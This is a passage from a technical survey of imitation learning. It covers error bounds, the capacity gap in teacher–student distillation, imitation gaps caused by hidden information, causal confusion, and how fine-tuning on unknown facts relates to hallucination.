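This kind of guarantee would not help the block-stacking robot. Its squared Hellinger distance from the person is about 1.55 if it always fails and 2 if it always stacks slowly, so the "best available policy" is the one that always fails. The results below address a different problem, that training may fail to find even the closest imitation.

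For the log loss, $C$ can be infinite. If a nearly perfect policy gives zero probability to an action that the supervisor takes once in a thousand runs, training on enough data will select a much worse policy that gives every action some probability. Even when every policy gives every action some probability, $C$ grows in proportion to the horizon $H$ on some tasks.

Suppose, for example, that the cup-washing robot can choose between only two policies. Policy A copies the supervisor perfectly except with a rare mug, which turns up once in 1,000 cups and for which it gives the right action a probability of only one half at every step. Policy B copies her perfectly except at one decisive moment in every attempt, when it takes the right action half the time. A spoils about one cup in 1,000, and B spoils about half. If the supervisor is deterministic and the task has $H$ steps, A's average log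 loss per demonstration is $(H/1000)\ln 2$ and B's is $\ln 2$. Training on plenty of demonstrations therefore selects B when the task is longer than 1,000 steps, and the cup task has 1,200.

The damage can be partly reduced. When the supervisor's probability for an action is never more than $W$ times the agent's, Rohatgi and colleagues bound $C$ by roughly $H\log W$, with a further penalty if the bound must hold with high confidence. Training several policies on separate parts of the data and comparing them removes that penalty. If the supervisor's probabilities are also available, as they often are when one language model is trained to imitate another, blending a little of them into the agent's own during training replaces $\log W$ with a term that grows only logarithmically, but the factor of $H$ remains.

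That factor also arises with other losses. On some tasks, any method that fits a policy by adding up a separate loss for each step must have $C$ at least proportional to $H$, even with unlimited demonstrations. The same limit applies to some methods that query the supervisor during training. However, the proof uses extreme tasks, with a separate policy for every step and a best available policy only $2^{-H}$ away from the supervisor's. For 20 steps, that distance is about one in a million, and 20 times that is still negligible. The theorem rules out a better general guarantee for such methods, but it is weak evidence that practical systems lose much this way.

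A method from statistics, the *$\rho$-estimator*, keeps $C$ constant however long the task is. It compares policies in pairs on complete demonstrations. If one policy gives a demonstration $x$ times the probability that its rival does, the estimator converts this ratio into the score

$$\tau(x)=\frac{\sqrt{1/x}-1}{\sqrt{1/x}+1},$$

which always lies between $-1$ and 1, with lower scores better. It then picks the policy with the lowest total against its toughest rival. No single demonstration can count for more than one point, so a few disastrous ones cannot outweigh the rest. In the mug example, A beats B by 0.17 points on each of 999 demonstrations and loses by about one point on the thousandth, so A wins easily. With neural networks, though, finding the toughest rival takes a second optimisation inside the first, over products of $H$ ratios. Rohatgi and colleagues consider this impractical.

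Rohatgi and colleagues also consider whether another algorithm could be both fast and accurate. They study simplified language models that learn weights for a fixed set of features. They prove that if *Learning Parities with Noise* is hard, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a constant $C$ for these models, or even a $C$ that grows much more slowly than every power of $H$. In that problem, the solver has to detect a hidden rule of the form "the number of ones in these positions is odd" from examples with some wrong answers. A fast enough algorithm for it would invalidate this argument but not the earlier results, which don't rely on a cryptographic assumption.

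The hardness result does not rule out a factor such as $\sqrt H$, and it does not cover learners that can see the supervisor's probabilities. For models with only two tokens, the same work gives an algorithm that learns the sequence in blocks of $K$ tokens and reduces $C$ to about $H/K$, but its computing time rises steeply with $K$.

### Searching among behaviours the agent can carry out

Recordings of a supervisor cannot show which of the agent's unavoidable mistakes will be costly. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues therefore let the agent practise. Their methods look for the policy that does best against the least favourable reward in a chosen set $\mathcal R$:

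$$\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \max_{r\in\mathcal R}\ \big(J_r(\pi^\star)-J_r(\pi)\big).$$

For a self-driving car, $\mathcal R$ might contain rewards for keeping to the centre of the lane and obeying speed limits. The agent's best policy depends heavily on which rewards $\mathcal R$ contains. If it contains only the reward for a standing tower, the block-stacking robot should always stack slowly, which earns 0.05 more than the person does. If it also contains the perverse reward for anything except slow stacking, the robot's best policy is to fail in 52.5 per cent of its attempts.

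Practice alone doesn't make the search easy. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues cite a proof that, for a horizon of $H$ steps and any number of policies up to $2^H$, some tasks require a number of queries proportional to the number of policies. With 40 steps, there can be about a trillion policies. The result holds even if the supervisor can tell the agent how much reward would follow any action, or if a simulator lets the agent try any action in any situation.

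Efficient methods shorten the search with *resets*. They start practice attempts from situations in the middle of a demonstration instead of always from the beginning. This works well if the agent could have reached those situations itself. A humanoid that practises dunking from a position beside the basketball hoop learns little of use if it can't jump that high, and would do better to practise a layup. An agent may also reach the supervisor's situation but be unable to finish the task, like a robot that brings a peg to a hole but lacks the sense of touch to insert it.

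The condition that makes resets safe is *reward-agnostic policy completeness*. Let $A^\pi_r(x,a)$ be the extra reward from taking action $a$ in situation $x$ and following $\pi$ afterwards, compared with following $\pi$ throughout. The completeness error is

$$\epsilon_\Pi=\max_{\pi\in\Pi,\ r\in\mathcal R}\Big(\mathbb E_x\big[\max_a A^\pi_r(x,a)\big]-\max_{\pi'\in\Pi}\mathbb E_x\,\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi'(x)}\big[A^\pi_r(x,a)\big]\Big),$$

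where $x$ runs over the supervisor's situations. The first term is the best improvement that any choice of actions could make, and the second is the best that the agent's own class allows. The agent doesn't have to match the supervisor's actions. It only needs other actions that are nearly as good.

With unlimited demonstrations, the shortfall is then at most

$$H\epsilon_\Pi+H^2\epsilon+H\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal R|}{m}},$$

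where $\epsilon$ is the error of the reinforcement learning step and $m$ is the number of training rounds. More practice shrinks the last two terms, but nothing shrinks the first. It grows only in proportion to $H$, and Espinosa-Dice and colleagues count this as avoiding compounding errors. Still, each step earns at most 1, so no shortfall can exceed $H$ anyway, and the bound says something only if $\epsilon_\Pi$ is below 1. It also takes no account of tasks in which no policy could recover from a slip, such as walking along a cliff.

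Their algorithm, GUITAR, can also reset the agent to situations from other recordings, such as those of a less skilled robot with the same body. According to the theory, these recordings work best when they cover the situations visited by the best policy the agent can carry out. The researchers tested this by training a simulated four-legged robot to cross a maze with a barrier across the supervisor's route. Of the methods that let the robot practise, only GUITAR solved the maze. Resetting to the supervisor's situations failed, and so did always starting from the beginning. In an easier version, a time limit kept the robot from reaching the second half of the supervisor's route, and GUITAR learned faster than the method that reset to the supervisor's situations.

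In another set of experiments, the agent had different limb lengths and joint ranges from the supervisor. Resetting the agent to the supervisor's situations was impossible because its body could not take up the same poses. GUITAR again learned faster than ordinary practice, while behaviour cloning did consistently poorly. However, these tests favoured GUITAR because its extra recordings came from the best policy available to the agent, which meant somebody had already solved the task with the agent's own body.

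An agent without a good option might instead stop, which can prevent a failure but doesn't complete the task. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) train an agent that follows one policy consistent with the demonstrations and halts as soon as any of a small set of rival policies would act differently. They designed it for environments that respond differently from the recorded one. It also needs recordings from the new environment, but these don't have to include the supervisor's actions. If no policy in the class matches the supervisor exactly, the agent's guarantees weaken gradually as the mismatch grows.

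### Small students and strong teachers

For language models, the supervisor is often a larger model, the *teacher*, and the agent a smaller one, the *student*. *Distillation* is the transfer of ability from teacher to student. Its simplest form is supervised fine-tuning on solutions the teacher wrote. Researchers call it a *capacity gap* when a student learns less from a stronger teacher than from a weaker one.

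Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, fine-tuned ten students on solutions to problems from a set of 7,500 in mathematics. One comparison set long, self-correcting solutions against short ones, both from teachers with 32 billion parameters. Another set a teacher with 72 billion parameters against one with 3 billion. The Qwen2.5 students had these average scores on five mathematics benchmarks:

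| Student's parameters | Long solutions | Short solutions | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Long solutions helped only the students with 7 billion parameters or more. The Llama students followed the same pattern, with long solutions starting to help somewhere between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Size wasn't the only factor, because a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics had a much smaller gap than a general model of the same size.

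The table leaves out how well the students did before this training. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) repeated the experiments with that baseline and found that most students had got worse. For those students, the table compares two scores that were both lower than where they started. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) trained students of 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on mathematics solutions of varying length. In 41 of 54 settings, the students scored lower than before the training, and short solutions were often harmful too.

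Kajitsuka and colleagues then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers were far ahead of the students, and let each teacher contribute its solutions to every problem it solved. Where distillation helped, the smallest students learned better from the smaller of two teachers in 8 of 11 tasks, but they learned better from short solutions than long ones in only 2 of 10. When one teacher was much more accurate than the other, its students did as well or better, and most of that advantage came from its supplying more correct solutions. The exact counts are uncertain because the tests had only about 100 questions per task and mostly used a single training run.

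Some of the gap comes from a shortage of data. In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) varied the number of long solutions used for training from 8,000 to 220,000. With 8,000, even a student with 14 billion parameters fell from 50 to 45 per cent accuracy, but with 16,000 it was well above its starting point. A 1.5-billion-parameter student needed 32,000 to slightly exceed its starting accuracy. The two smallest students never recovered, and even with all 220,000 solutions, the 0.5-billion-parameter model fell from 14 to 11 per cent and the 1-billion-parameter model from 24 to 15.

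The students seem to learn the style of long reasoning before they learn the reasoning itself. After 8,000 examples, the share of answers with phrases such as "check again" rose from below 5 per cent to about 75 per cent. Luo and colleagues also tested the models on plain arithmetic. A 7-billion-parameter student's answers grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600, while its accuracy dropped sharply. The extra steps gave it more chances to make mistakes, and it kept repeating them when it rechecked its work.

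*Beyond Imitation* (2026) measures more directly whether a demonstration is within a student's reach, by giving the student the first part of a teacher's correct solution and testing whether it can finish the rest. Students with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters succeeded 71, 85 and 92 per cent of the time. On the solutions that were hardest for the smallest student, it succeeded 48 per cent of the time and the largest student 85 per cent. Shorter demonstrations aren't always easier to learn from. In *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026), two teachers were equally accurate, but the student of the terser one scored 56.9 and the other student scored 59.0. A very compressed argument may leave out steps that a small model needs. A gap between teacher and student seems to matter in pretraining too. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) reports that a larger or longer-trained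 teacher can produce a worse student.

*Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, November 2026) compared three teachers for a 9-billion-parameter student that scored 7.1 out of 100 on 172 programming problems. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes its own attempts, and training favours each token according to how much more probable it is under the teacher than under the student. One teacher was a copy of the student that had already improved through reinforcement learning and scored 14.7. The other two were stronger models that scored 30.4 and 35.0. After ten updates, the student reached 13.6 on average with the weakest teacher but fell below 4 with either of the stronger ones.

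On-policy distillation lowers the KL divergence from student to teacher, the same direction as KL(robot, human) in the block-stacking example. The students of the strong teachers also ended up doing something easy and unsuccessful. Their reasoning shrank from roughly 60,000 tokens to about 1,500 during training, and their programs got worse. The two failures may have the same cause, but Ma did not establish why the reasoning collapsed. Nearly all of the student's tokens were among each teacher's 50 most likely choices, so the strong teachers had not ruled them out. They only gave the student's reasoning a lower probability throughout.

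The results of copying written solutions depended on who wrote them. When the teacher that scored 35.0 wrote them, copying did much less harm than training on that teacher's feedback on the student's own attempts. The student's average stayed almost unchanged at 6.9, and its best-of-five score rose from 15.1 to 20.2. After one round of training on solutions from Kimi K3, a strong Chinese model, the student scored only 0.33. It had picked up the terse planning in those solutions, but its programs rarely compiled.

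Ma predicted that the closer teacher would also win in mathematics, and it did. A student with 1.5 billion parameters rose from 47.4 per cent to 55.2 per cent when an improved version of itself was the teacher, and to 48.2 per cent when the teacher was a stronger model with 32 billion parameters. In both mathematics and programming the close teacher was made from the student, so it is still unclear whether an unrelated teacher would do as well if it found the student's reasoning equally probable. Producing the close teacher for programming took about 747 million tokens of reinforcement learning, some 20 times as many as the student then trained on to learn from it.

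## When the supervisor knows more than the agent

A supervisor can also be hard to copy because she knows something the agent cannot observe. Suppose she can feel a film of grease on a cup, while the robot has only cameras. She washes greasy cups twice and clean ones once. Both kinds look the same to the robot, so in its recordings the same picture is sometimes followed by a second wash and sometimes not. If a fifth of her cups were greasy, the trained robot washes a random fifth of its own cups twice. The robot could detect grease by tilting a cup under the lamp and looking for a shine, but it never learns to do this because she didn't need to.

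The reward the robot loses in this way is its *imitation gap*. The term comes from *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020), where it refers to the difference between the supervisor's policy and the policy the agent learns by imitating it.

### Averaging over what the agent cannot see

Let $s$ be the full situation, which the supervisor sees, and $o=f(s)$ the part of it that the agent sees. If the agent's class contains every policy that depends only on $o$, Weihs and colleagues prove that cloning with the log loss and unlimited data produces

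$$\hat\pi(a\mid o)=\mathbb E\big[\pi^\star(a\mid s)\ \big|\ f(s)=o\big].$$

The agent has to respond the same way to all situations that look alike to it. The log loss over a group of such situations is lowest when the agent's probabilities equal the supervisor's average probabilities over the group. More demonstrations give a better estimate of this average but do not change it.

The lighthouse example shows how poorly the average can perform. An agent starts at position 0 on a line from $-N$ to $N$, and the goal is equally likely to be at either end. The teacher sees the goal and always tells the agent to walk straight towards it. The agent remembers its own moves but, in the simplest version, recognises an end only when it gets there. Suppose the training data cover situations from all over the line, including ones that the teacher's own walks would never reach. Until the agent has seen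 an end, half the examples that match its view are labelled "left" and half "right", so it learns to flip a coin at every step.

After $t$ coin flips, the average squared distance from the start is $t$, so the agent needs $N^2$ steps on average to reach an end. For $N=10$ that is 100 steps. Half the time it reaches the wrong end and has to walk another 20 steps to the goal, which raises the average to 110. A deliberate search would walk to one end and turn back if the goal was missing, taking either 10 or 30 steps. On a line ten times as long, the search takes at most 300 steps, while the coin-flipping agent needs about 10,000 just to reach an end. But the teacher always knows which direction is right, so its advice does not teach the agent to search.

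Weihs and colleagues tested a two-dimensional version, varying how far the teacher and the agent could see. When the teacher saw exactly as far as the agent, the agent did nearly as well as its range of view allowed. Performance dropped sharply when the teacher saw even a little further, though the largest differences did not always give the worst results. A less informed teacher can therefore be better, and some methods train teachers to be easy to copy.

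### Adding a reward or a prior

The remedy that Weihs and colleagues propose, ADVISOR, copies the teacher where the agent can predict the teacher's actions and uses reinforcement learning elsewhere. The agent's network has a second output, $\pi_{\text{aux}}$, which learns only by imitation and serves to measure how predictable the teacher is. In each situation, the loss is

$$w\cdot(\text{imitation loss})+(1-w)\cdot(\text{reinforcement learning loss}),\qquad w=e^{-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star,\,\pi_{\text{aux}})},$$

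where the constant $\alpha$ sets how quickly the agent stops copying. In the middle of the lighthouse line, $\pi_{\text{aux}}$ gives a probability of one half to the action that the teacher is certain about. The KL divergence is then $\ln 2$, and $w=2^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha=4$ this is about 0.06, so the agent learns almost entirely from reward. Once it has seen an end, it can predict the teacher perfectly, and $w$ rises to 1.

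In one test, the agent faces four doors. Three are unlocked. One of these, chosen afresh each time, gives a reward of 2, and the other two give $-2$. The fourth door always gives 1 but needs a ten-digit code. The supervisor knows which door gives 2 and goes straight to it. An agent that copies the supervisor opens an unlocked door at random, for an average reward of $-2/3$. Pure imitation scored $-0.59$, and pure reinforcement learning scored 0. Methods that combined the two without ADVISOR's weighting scored $-0.17$, while ADVISOR scored 1. Starting with imitation can be worse than not imitating, because the agent first has to unlearn its habit of opening unlocked doors.

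ADVISOR's advantage was smaller on more ordinary tasks. When a simulated robot had to reach a given point in a house, ADVISOR succeeded 88.2 per cent of the time, against 79.0 for reinforcement learning and 76.7 for imitation. When the robot had to find a given type of object, reinforcement learning alone did slightly better, with 31.6 per cent against ADVISOR's 29.9. ADVISOR also needs a reward, and people often choose imitation to avoid needing one.

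The method in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) does not use a reward signal. In the paper's main example, one of two doors leads to gold, with a reward of 10, and the other to a tiger, with a reward of $-100$. The expert knows which is which and opens the right door. An agent that copies the expert without this knowledge chooses at random and gets $-45$ on average, ignoring the discount on later rewards. If it first listened for the tiger, which has a reward of $-1$, and heard perfectly, it would get a total of 9.

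Their method starts with inverse reinforcement learning, adjusted to account for the expert knowing where the tiger was. This shows that gold is good and tigers are bad, but not how valuable listening is, because the expert never listens. The designers therefore add a prior belief that a step spent listening earns $k$ times the best possible reward. The agent then practises in a simulator and learns the policy with the highest expected reward, given its uncertainty about both the rewards and the tiger's location.

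If $k$ is too low, the agent soon guesses which door to open. As $k$ rises towards 1, it listens for longer and finds the gold more often, but at $k=1$ listening gives as much reward as the gold, so the agent listens forever. In a larger maze, intermediate values of $k$ produced about the same behaviour as a hand-written reward, while an agent without the prior initially chose its door at random.

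Vuorio and colleagues say that the problem would be unsolvable without the prior, and they assume that the designers know in advance where exploration is safe. That knowledge is easy to specify for a problem with two doors and a tiger, but specifying it for a robot in a kitchen could be most of the work.

### The teacher that sees an enlarged picture

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You LEAP*, found an imitation gap in models that answer questions about images. The answer often depends on a tiny detail, such as the lettering on a distant sign. Several recent methods train the model by on-policy distillation, with a frozen copy as the teacher. The student sees the whole image, while the teacher sees an enlarged crop of the part that matters. The detail typically takes up 1.1 per cent of the student's visual tokens and 68 per cent of the teacher's. Before distillation, the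 crop raises the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 50.6 to 77.2 per cent.

Developers hoped the student would learn to see small details without zooming in. One such method, Vision-OPD, raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on six benchmarks from 70.5 to 76.8. But Dai and colleagues found two problems in four released students of this size. The original model agreed with false claims about an image 35 per cent of the time, and the students did so 14 to 28 percentage points more often. The original model also used its zoom tool on every question, while the students used it on 7 to 59 per cent. Letting the students decide when to zoom lowered their accuracy.

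The averaging result explains much of this. Let $T$ be the teacher's answer probabilities, $\bar T$ their average over all images that the student can't tell apart, and $p$ the student's probabilities. Then

$$\mathbb E\,\mathrm{KL}(T,p)=\mathbb E\,\mathrm{KL}(T,\bar T)+\mathbb E\,\mathrm{KL}(\bar T,p).$$

Training can reduce only the second term. The first depends on what the student can see, and in the middle of the lighthouse line it equals $\ln 2$. The teacher's correct answers depend on the detail, so they average out across images that look alike to the student. The teacher is equally confident on all of these images, so the student copies that confidence in full. These methods often minimise the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which can exaggerate the student's confidence. If the teacher is certain of one answer on 70 per cent of the images in a group and certain of the other on the rest,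 the student that minimises it gives the first answer a probability of about 82 per cent.

The averages also explain why the agent doesn't zoom in. Suppose a correct answer to a yes-or-no question earns a reward of 1 and looking more closely reduces the reward by 0.1. If both answers are equally likely, an agent that looks earns 0.9 and one that guesses earns 0.5 on average. A teacher that already knows the answer never looks, so its average probability of looking is zero. Dai and colleagues prove that reweighting the teacher's answers cannot change this.

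ADVISOR's reward term could in principle teach the agent to look for information, but it has no effect where the teacher's action is fully predictable, because $w$ is then 1. If the teacher always does the same thing at the entrance to a maze, ADVISOR copies that action, even when going to look at a map first would earn more reward.

LEAP, the method that Dai and colleagues propose, adds two training signals that do not come from the teacher's answers:

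- To learn where to look, the student draws a box to zoom in on and earns a reward for how well it overlaps the box that defined the teacher's crop.
- To learn when to look, the student answers each question several times without zooming. Training makes it more inclined to zoom on the questions it often gets wrong.

The student still learns from the teacher what to answer. The 4-billion-parameter LEAP model averaged 82.2 on the six benchmarks, against 80.5 for the best of the earlier students, and used its zoom tool on 87 per cent of questions. On a benchmark of fine details, it scored 69.6 per cent when it chose its own views, about the same as the 69.5 per cent it scored when given the correct view.

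The student needed both signals, where to look and when to look. With neither, it zoomed on 13 per cent of questions. Training it only on where to look raised this to 33 per cent, and training it only on when to look lowered it to 2 per cent. When a reward for correct answers replaced the overlap reward, 43 per cent of zooms landed on the right detail, compared with 79 per cent with LEAP. The share was lower because a student that still has the whole image can answer correctly after zooming in on the wrong place.

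LEAP reduces the gap but doesn't close it. Its model still agrees with false claims 10 points more often than the original, and abstains much less often when the researchers mask the evidence. LEAP also relies on the teacher's extra information already being in the student's image, as it is in this task, so that the student can zoom in on it. The student couldn't do this if the information were in a private document that only the teacher had read.

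### Copying a signal instead of its cause

An agent that doesn't know the reason for an action may rely on something else that predicts it. In the lighthouse example, suppose the agent trains only on recordings of the teacher's own walks. After the first step in these recordings, the direction of the last move always predicts the next one. The agent therefore picks its first direction at random and keeps going that way, so half the time it heads for the wrong end. The last move indicates where the goal is only if the teacher chose it, because the teacher knows the goal's location and the agent does not.

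This is *causal confusion*, in which the agent responds to a signal that accompanies the action instead of to the action's cause. The standard example is from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). A network learns to drive from a camera that shows both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on. It predicts the recorded actions well, but on the road it doesn't brake for a pedestrian, because the light is off until somebody brakes. The same network drives well when the dashboard is covered. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) calls this the "latching problem" and treats the hazard on the road as a hidden cause of both the braking and the light. The ditch that misled ALVINN was an early case.

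Testing the network on held-back recordings does not expose the fault. If a driver presses or releases the brake once every 50 frames, a network that always repeats the previous action is right on 98 per cent of frames. But if it starts driving with the brake off, it never brakes. When de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the screen in the game *Pong*, the network predicted the actions in held-back recordings better but scored lower when it played. They also cite a driving experiment in which a network that saw the car's past positions predicted the driver's actions better than one that did not, but covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions, though the number of collisions varied widely.

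If the input has $n$ separate features, any of the $2^n$ subsets could be the real causes of the expert's actions. They train one network that can work with any subset, then try different subsets in the environment and keep the one that earns the most reward. In two simple control tasks, this took tens of attempts. The agent can also ask the expert what to do in situations where different subsets lead to different actions. This took far fewer questions than DAgger but did not work on Atari games. Either way, the agent needs information that the recordings do not contain, and inputs that are separated into meaningful features, which camera images are not by themselves.

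The problem persists in current robots. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, keep a large robot model fixed and train a small network to correct it. When the robot goes wrong, a person takes over, and the small network learns the difference between the person's action and the model's. In a simulated task of placing a soft pad on a target, the robot succeeded 57.5 per cent of the time without corrections and 95 per cent with them. When the small network also received the model's action as input, the success rate was only 40 per cent. These figures come from few trials.

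Guo and colleagues explain that a network that is given the intended action can subtract it, and then has to learn the person's whole action from scratch. Their proof assumes a network that can represent any function, so it shows that this shortcut exists but not that a real network must use it.

Researchers disagree about why imitation fails here. Guo and colleagues mention earlier work that attributes the failure to the agent's errors, which lead it into unfamiliar situations, rather than to causal confusion. The two explanations overlap, because a misleading signal does harm only when it stops matching the action, and the agent's own behaviour usually causes that mismatch. Guo and colleagues consider the problem unsolved, because the less demanding fixes have each worked for only one kind of signal and DAgger requires a lot of labelling by the supervisor.

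### Answers whose facts the model does not know

People who write example answers for a language model know facts that the model may lack. Suppose the examples include the question "Where is Benedict located?" and the answer "Hubbard County". A model that lacks this fact can't work out why the answer is right, but it can copy the practice of answering such questions with a place name. The writer may have been unsure and looked the answer up, but the example doesn't include the doubt or the search.

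Several researchers therefore suspected that supervised fine-tuning teaches models to make things up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on Google's PaLM 2. They asked the model each question many times, with different sample questions in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on equally sized datasets with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the copies on other questions.

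The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and its test accuracy fell in proportion to the number of unknown facts it had learned. If training stopped when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, the unknown examples did almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes through a set of only unknown facts, accuracy was 25.8 per cent, compared with 37.5 per cent when training stopped early. Accuracy on the facts the model had known best fell from 95.6 to 55.8 per cent. Removing the unknown examples made long training much safer without lowering accuracy.

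*Stick to What You Know* (2026) reproduces the effect and cites similar findings for long answers and for individual claims in instruction data. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) repeats the experiment on Qwen and Llama models, with 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on other facts the model already knew reached 93 per cent, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. Accuracy stayed stable when the training set contained only known facts.

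The cause is still in dispute. Kaplan and colleagues taught a model invented facts and conclude that new facts mainly interfere with the stored facts they resemble. When the invented facts were about made-up names that resembled real ones, the model forgot real facts, and it forgot more as the number of names grew. For example, after learning that a made-up city called Bergadena is in Greece, it made mistakes about Milan. When the facts were about random strings of letters and digits, it forgot almost nothing, even after a million of them. If the model were simply copying the habit of answering whether or not it knows, both kinds of facts should have done similar harm.

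This is good evidence against copying as the main reason models lose what they knew. However, the study counts an error as a hallucination only if the model could answer the question before training. The original worry also covers questions the model could never answer, and copying has some support as an explanation for those errors, so both explanations could be right for different kinds of error. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work that found a fine-tuned model responds to unfamiliar questions the way its training examples responded to unfamiliar facts.

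Kaplan and colleagues also tested two ways to limit the forgetting. One trains only the network's attention layers, which lets the model learn the question-and-answer format but almost none of the new facts. The other, *self-distillation*, penalises the model for moving away from the answer probabilities of an earlier copy of itself. It cut the forgetting from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. On an ordinary set of 15,000 instruction examples, standard fine-tuning lowered accuracy on known facts by 2.6 points, while self-distillation raised it by 3.1. A judging model rated the two versions' answers about equally good.

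## Producing demonstrations the agent can copy

The block-stacking robot fails because its teacher takes 3 seconds to build a stack and the robot needs 10. If she slowed down to 10 seconds for every stack and still let 5 per cent of them collapse, the robot could match her exactly, reducing the total variation distance to zero. For a robot that always failed, the distance would still be 0.95.

To help in this way, the supervisor has to know that speed is the problem. Watching a robot reveals some of its limits, but not which policies its network can represent. People also often don't notice what they rely on. A supervisor who detects grease on a cup by touch may believe she is going by its look. She also has to do the job within the robot's limits, which may be harder than doing it her own way, just as a touch typist is slower with two fingers.

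### Meeting halfway

Christiano's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* describes a procedure in which a discriminator helps the supervisor find these limits:

1. The supervisor and the agent each attempt the task, and the discriminator trains to tell their attempts apart.
2. The agent changes its behaviour until the discriminator takes it for the supervisor. It has no other source of reward.
3. The supervisor finds out what gives her away. She looks for a way to reach the goal that the discriminator takes for the agent's, but she must always complete the task.
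4. The discriminator trains on the new attempts, and the process repeats until somebody is stuck.

Without step 3, this is ordinary adversarial imitation. The procedure assumes that the discriminator can learn to distinguish success from failure. Since the supervisor always completes the task, an agent that the discriminator can't distinguish from her must be completing it too. If the discriminator can always distinguish them, it has split the ways of doing the task into those only the supervisor can manage and those only the agent can manage.

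Christiano calls what the agent can learn by imitating the supervisor the "intersection" of the agent's and supervisor's abilities, which may be much smaller than either one's abilities. For example, if the supervisor can only walk and the agent can only crawl, each can cross a room, but the agent can't learn to move at all by imitating the supervisor.

Christiano's companion essay, *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, describes a video game in which people sometimes collect a star but the agent cannot learn to. The discriminator may learn the rule that whoever collects a star is human. The agent then keeps trying to collect stars and may end up with very few points, although it could score as high as a person. To fix this, the supervisor first inspects the discriminator. If it is a linear model, she may be able to read the rule off its coefficients. Otherwise she can play the game and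 see what makes it classify her as human. She then stops collecting stars, so her demonstrations lose whatever the stars were worth, but she goes on playing for points. The discriminator now has to use some other difference between her and the agent. If that difference is the score, the agent will be trained to earn points.

Most differences are harder to remove than a star. For example, a person may be unable to move through the game the way the agent does. Christiano suggests that she could steer a character with commands such as "move to point X" and leave the movements to software, or that an optimiser could search for a path close to hers that the discriminator mistakes for the agent's. Teleoperation similarly lets a person demonstrate a task through the robot's own arm. This removes the difference in bodies, but the operator can still learn things the robot doesn't know by looking around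 the room.

Christiano admits further difficulties. The supervisor has to understand what the discriminator has learned, and may need explanations from it or extensive help from other AI systems. The procedure takes a lot of labour, so he hopes to train an agent once and involve people only occasionally afterwards. Experience with adversarial training suggests that the agent and the discriminator must stay roughly equal in strength. Some other method also has to take the agent from the intersection to its full abilities, and Christiano is unsure how often that would work.

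Neither essay reports an experiment, but Christiano points out that researchers already adapt to their systems' limits without saying so. They pick tasks that current systems can manage and demonstrate them in ways those systems can copy.

### Acting to teach

A supervisor may teach an agent more by changing her usual behaviour, even when the agent could copy it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the person's reward, but only she knows what it depends on, and the robot must work this out from her actions. The paper observes that making coffee efficiently while a robot watches is an inefficient way to teach it. The person would do better to show it where the spare coffee is and what to do if the pot has been left on the hot plate.

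In one of their examples, a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her and a staple $1-\theta$. The robot at first considers every $\theta$ from 0 to 1 equally likely, and the true value is 0.52. If she considers only the value of her own two items, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot learns that $\theta$ is above one half, estimates it at 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, her items are worth 0.04 less, but the robot concludes that she likes both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

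Making one of each is the better demonstration when 51 is more than both $92\theta$ and $92(1-\theta)$, which is true for $\theta$ between about 0.45 and 0.55. Averaged over all values of $\theta$, the gain is tiny, from 69 to about 69.3. The advantage of teaching is easier to see in a navigation task with two areas of high reward. An expert heads for the better one, so the robot learns little beyond its location. An instructive demonstration visits both, which helps the robot estimate the rewards more accurately.

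This advice suits a robot that infers the reward, but one that clones actions would learn to make the same detour every time. The best demonstration therefore depends on how the agent learns, so the supervisor has to consider that as well as the task. For this reason, Osa and colleagues suggest that people may find ordinary, nearly optimal demonstrations easier to give.

Teaching can also go wrong. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, finds that teaching can be much more efficient than imitation learning. But the work also studies a case where a robot helps a person choose among slot machines while she is still finding out which pays best. She can use her choices purely as messages to the robot. The pair can then learn as well as is possible if the robot decodes the messages correctly, but the results can be arbitrarily bad if it uses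 a different code from hers.

### Teachers trained to be copied

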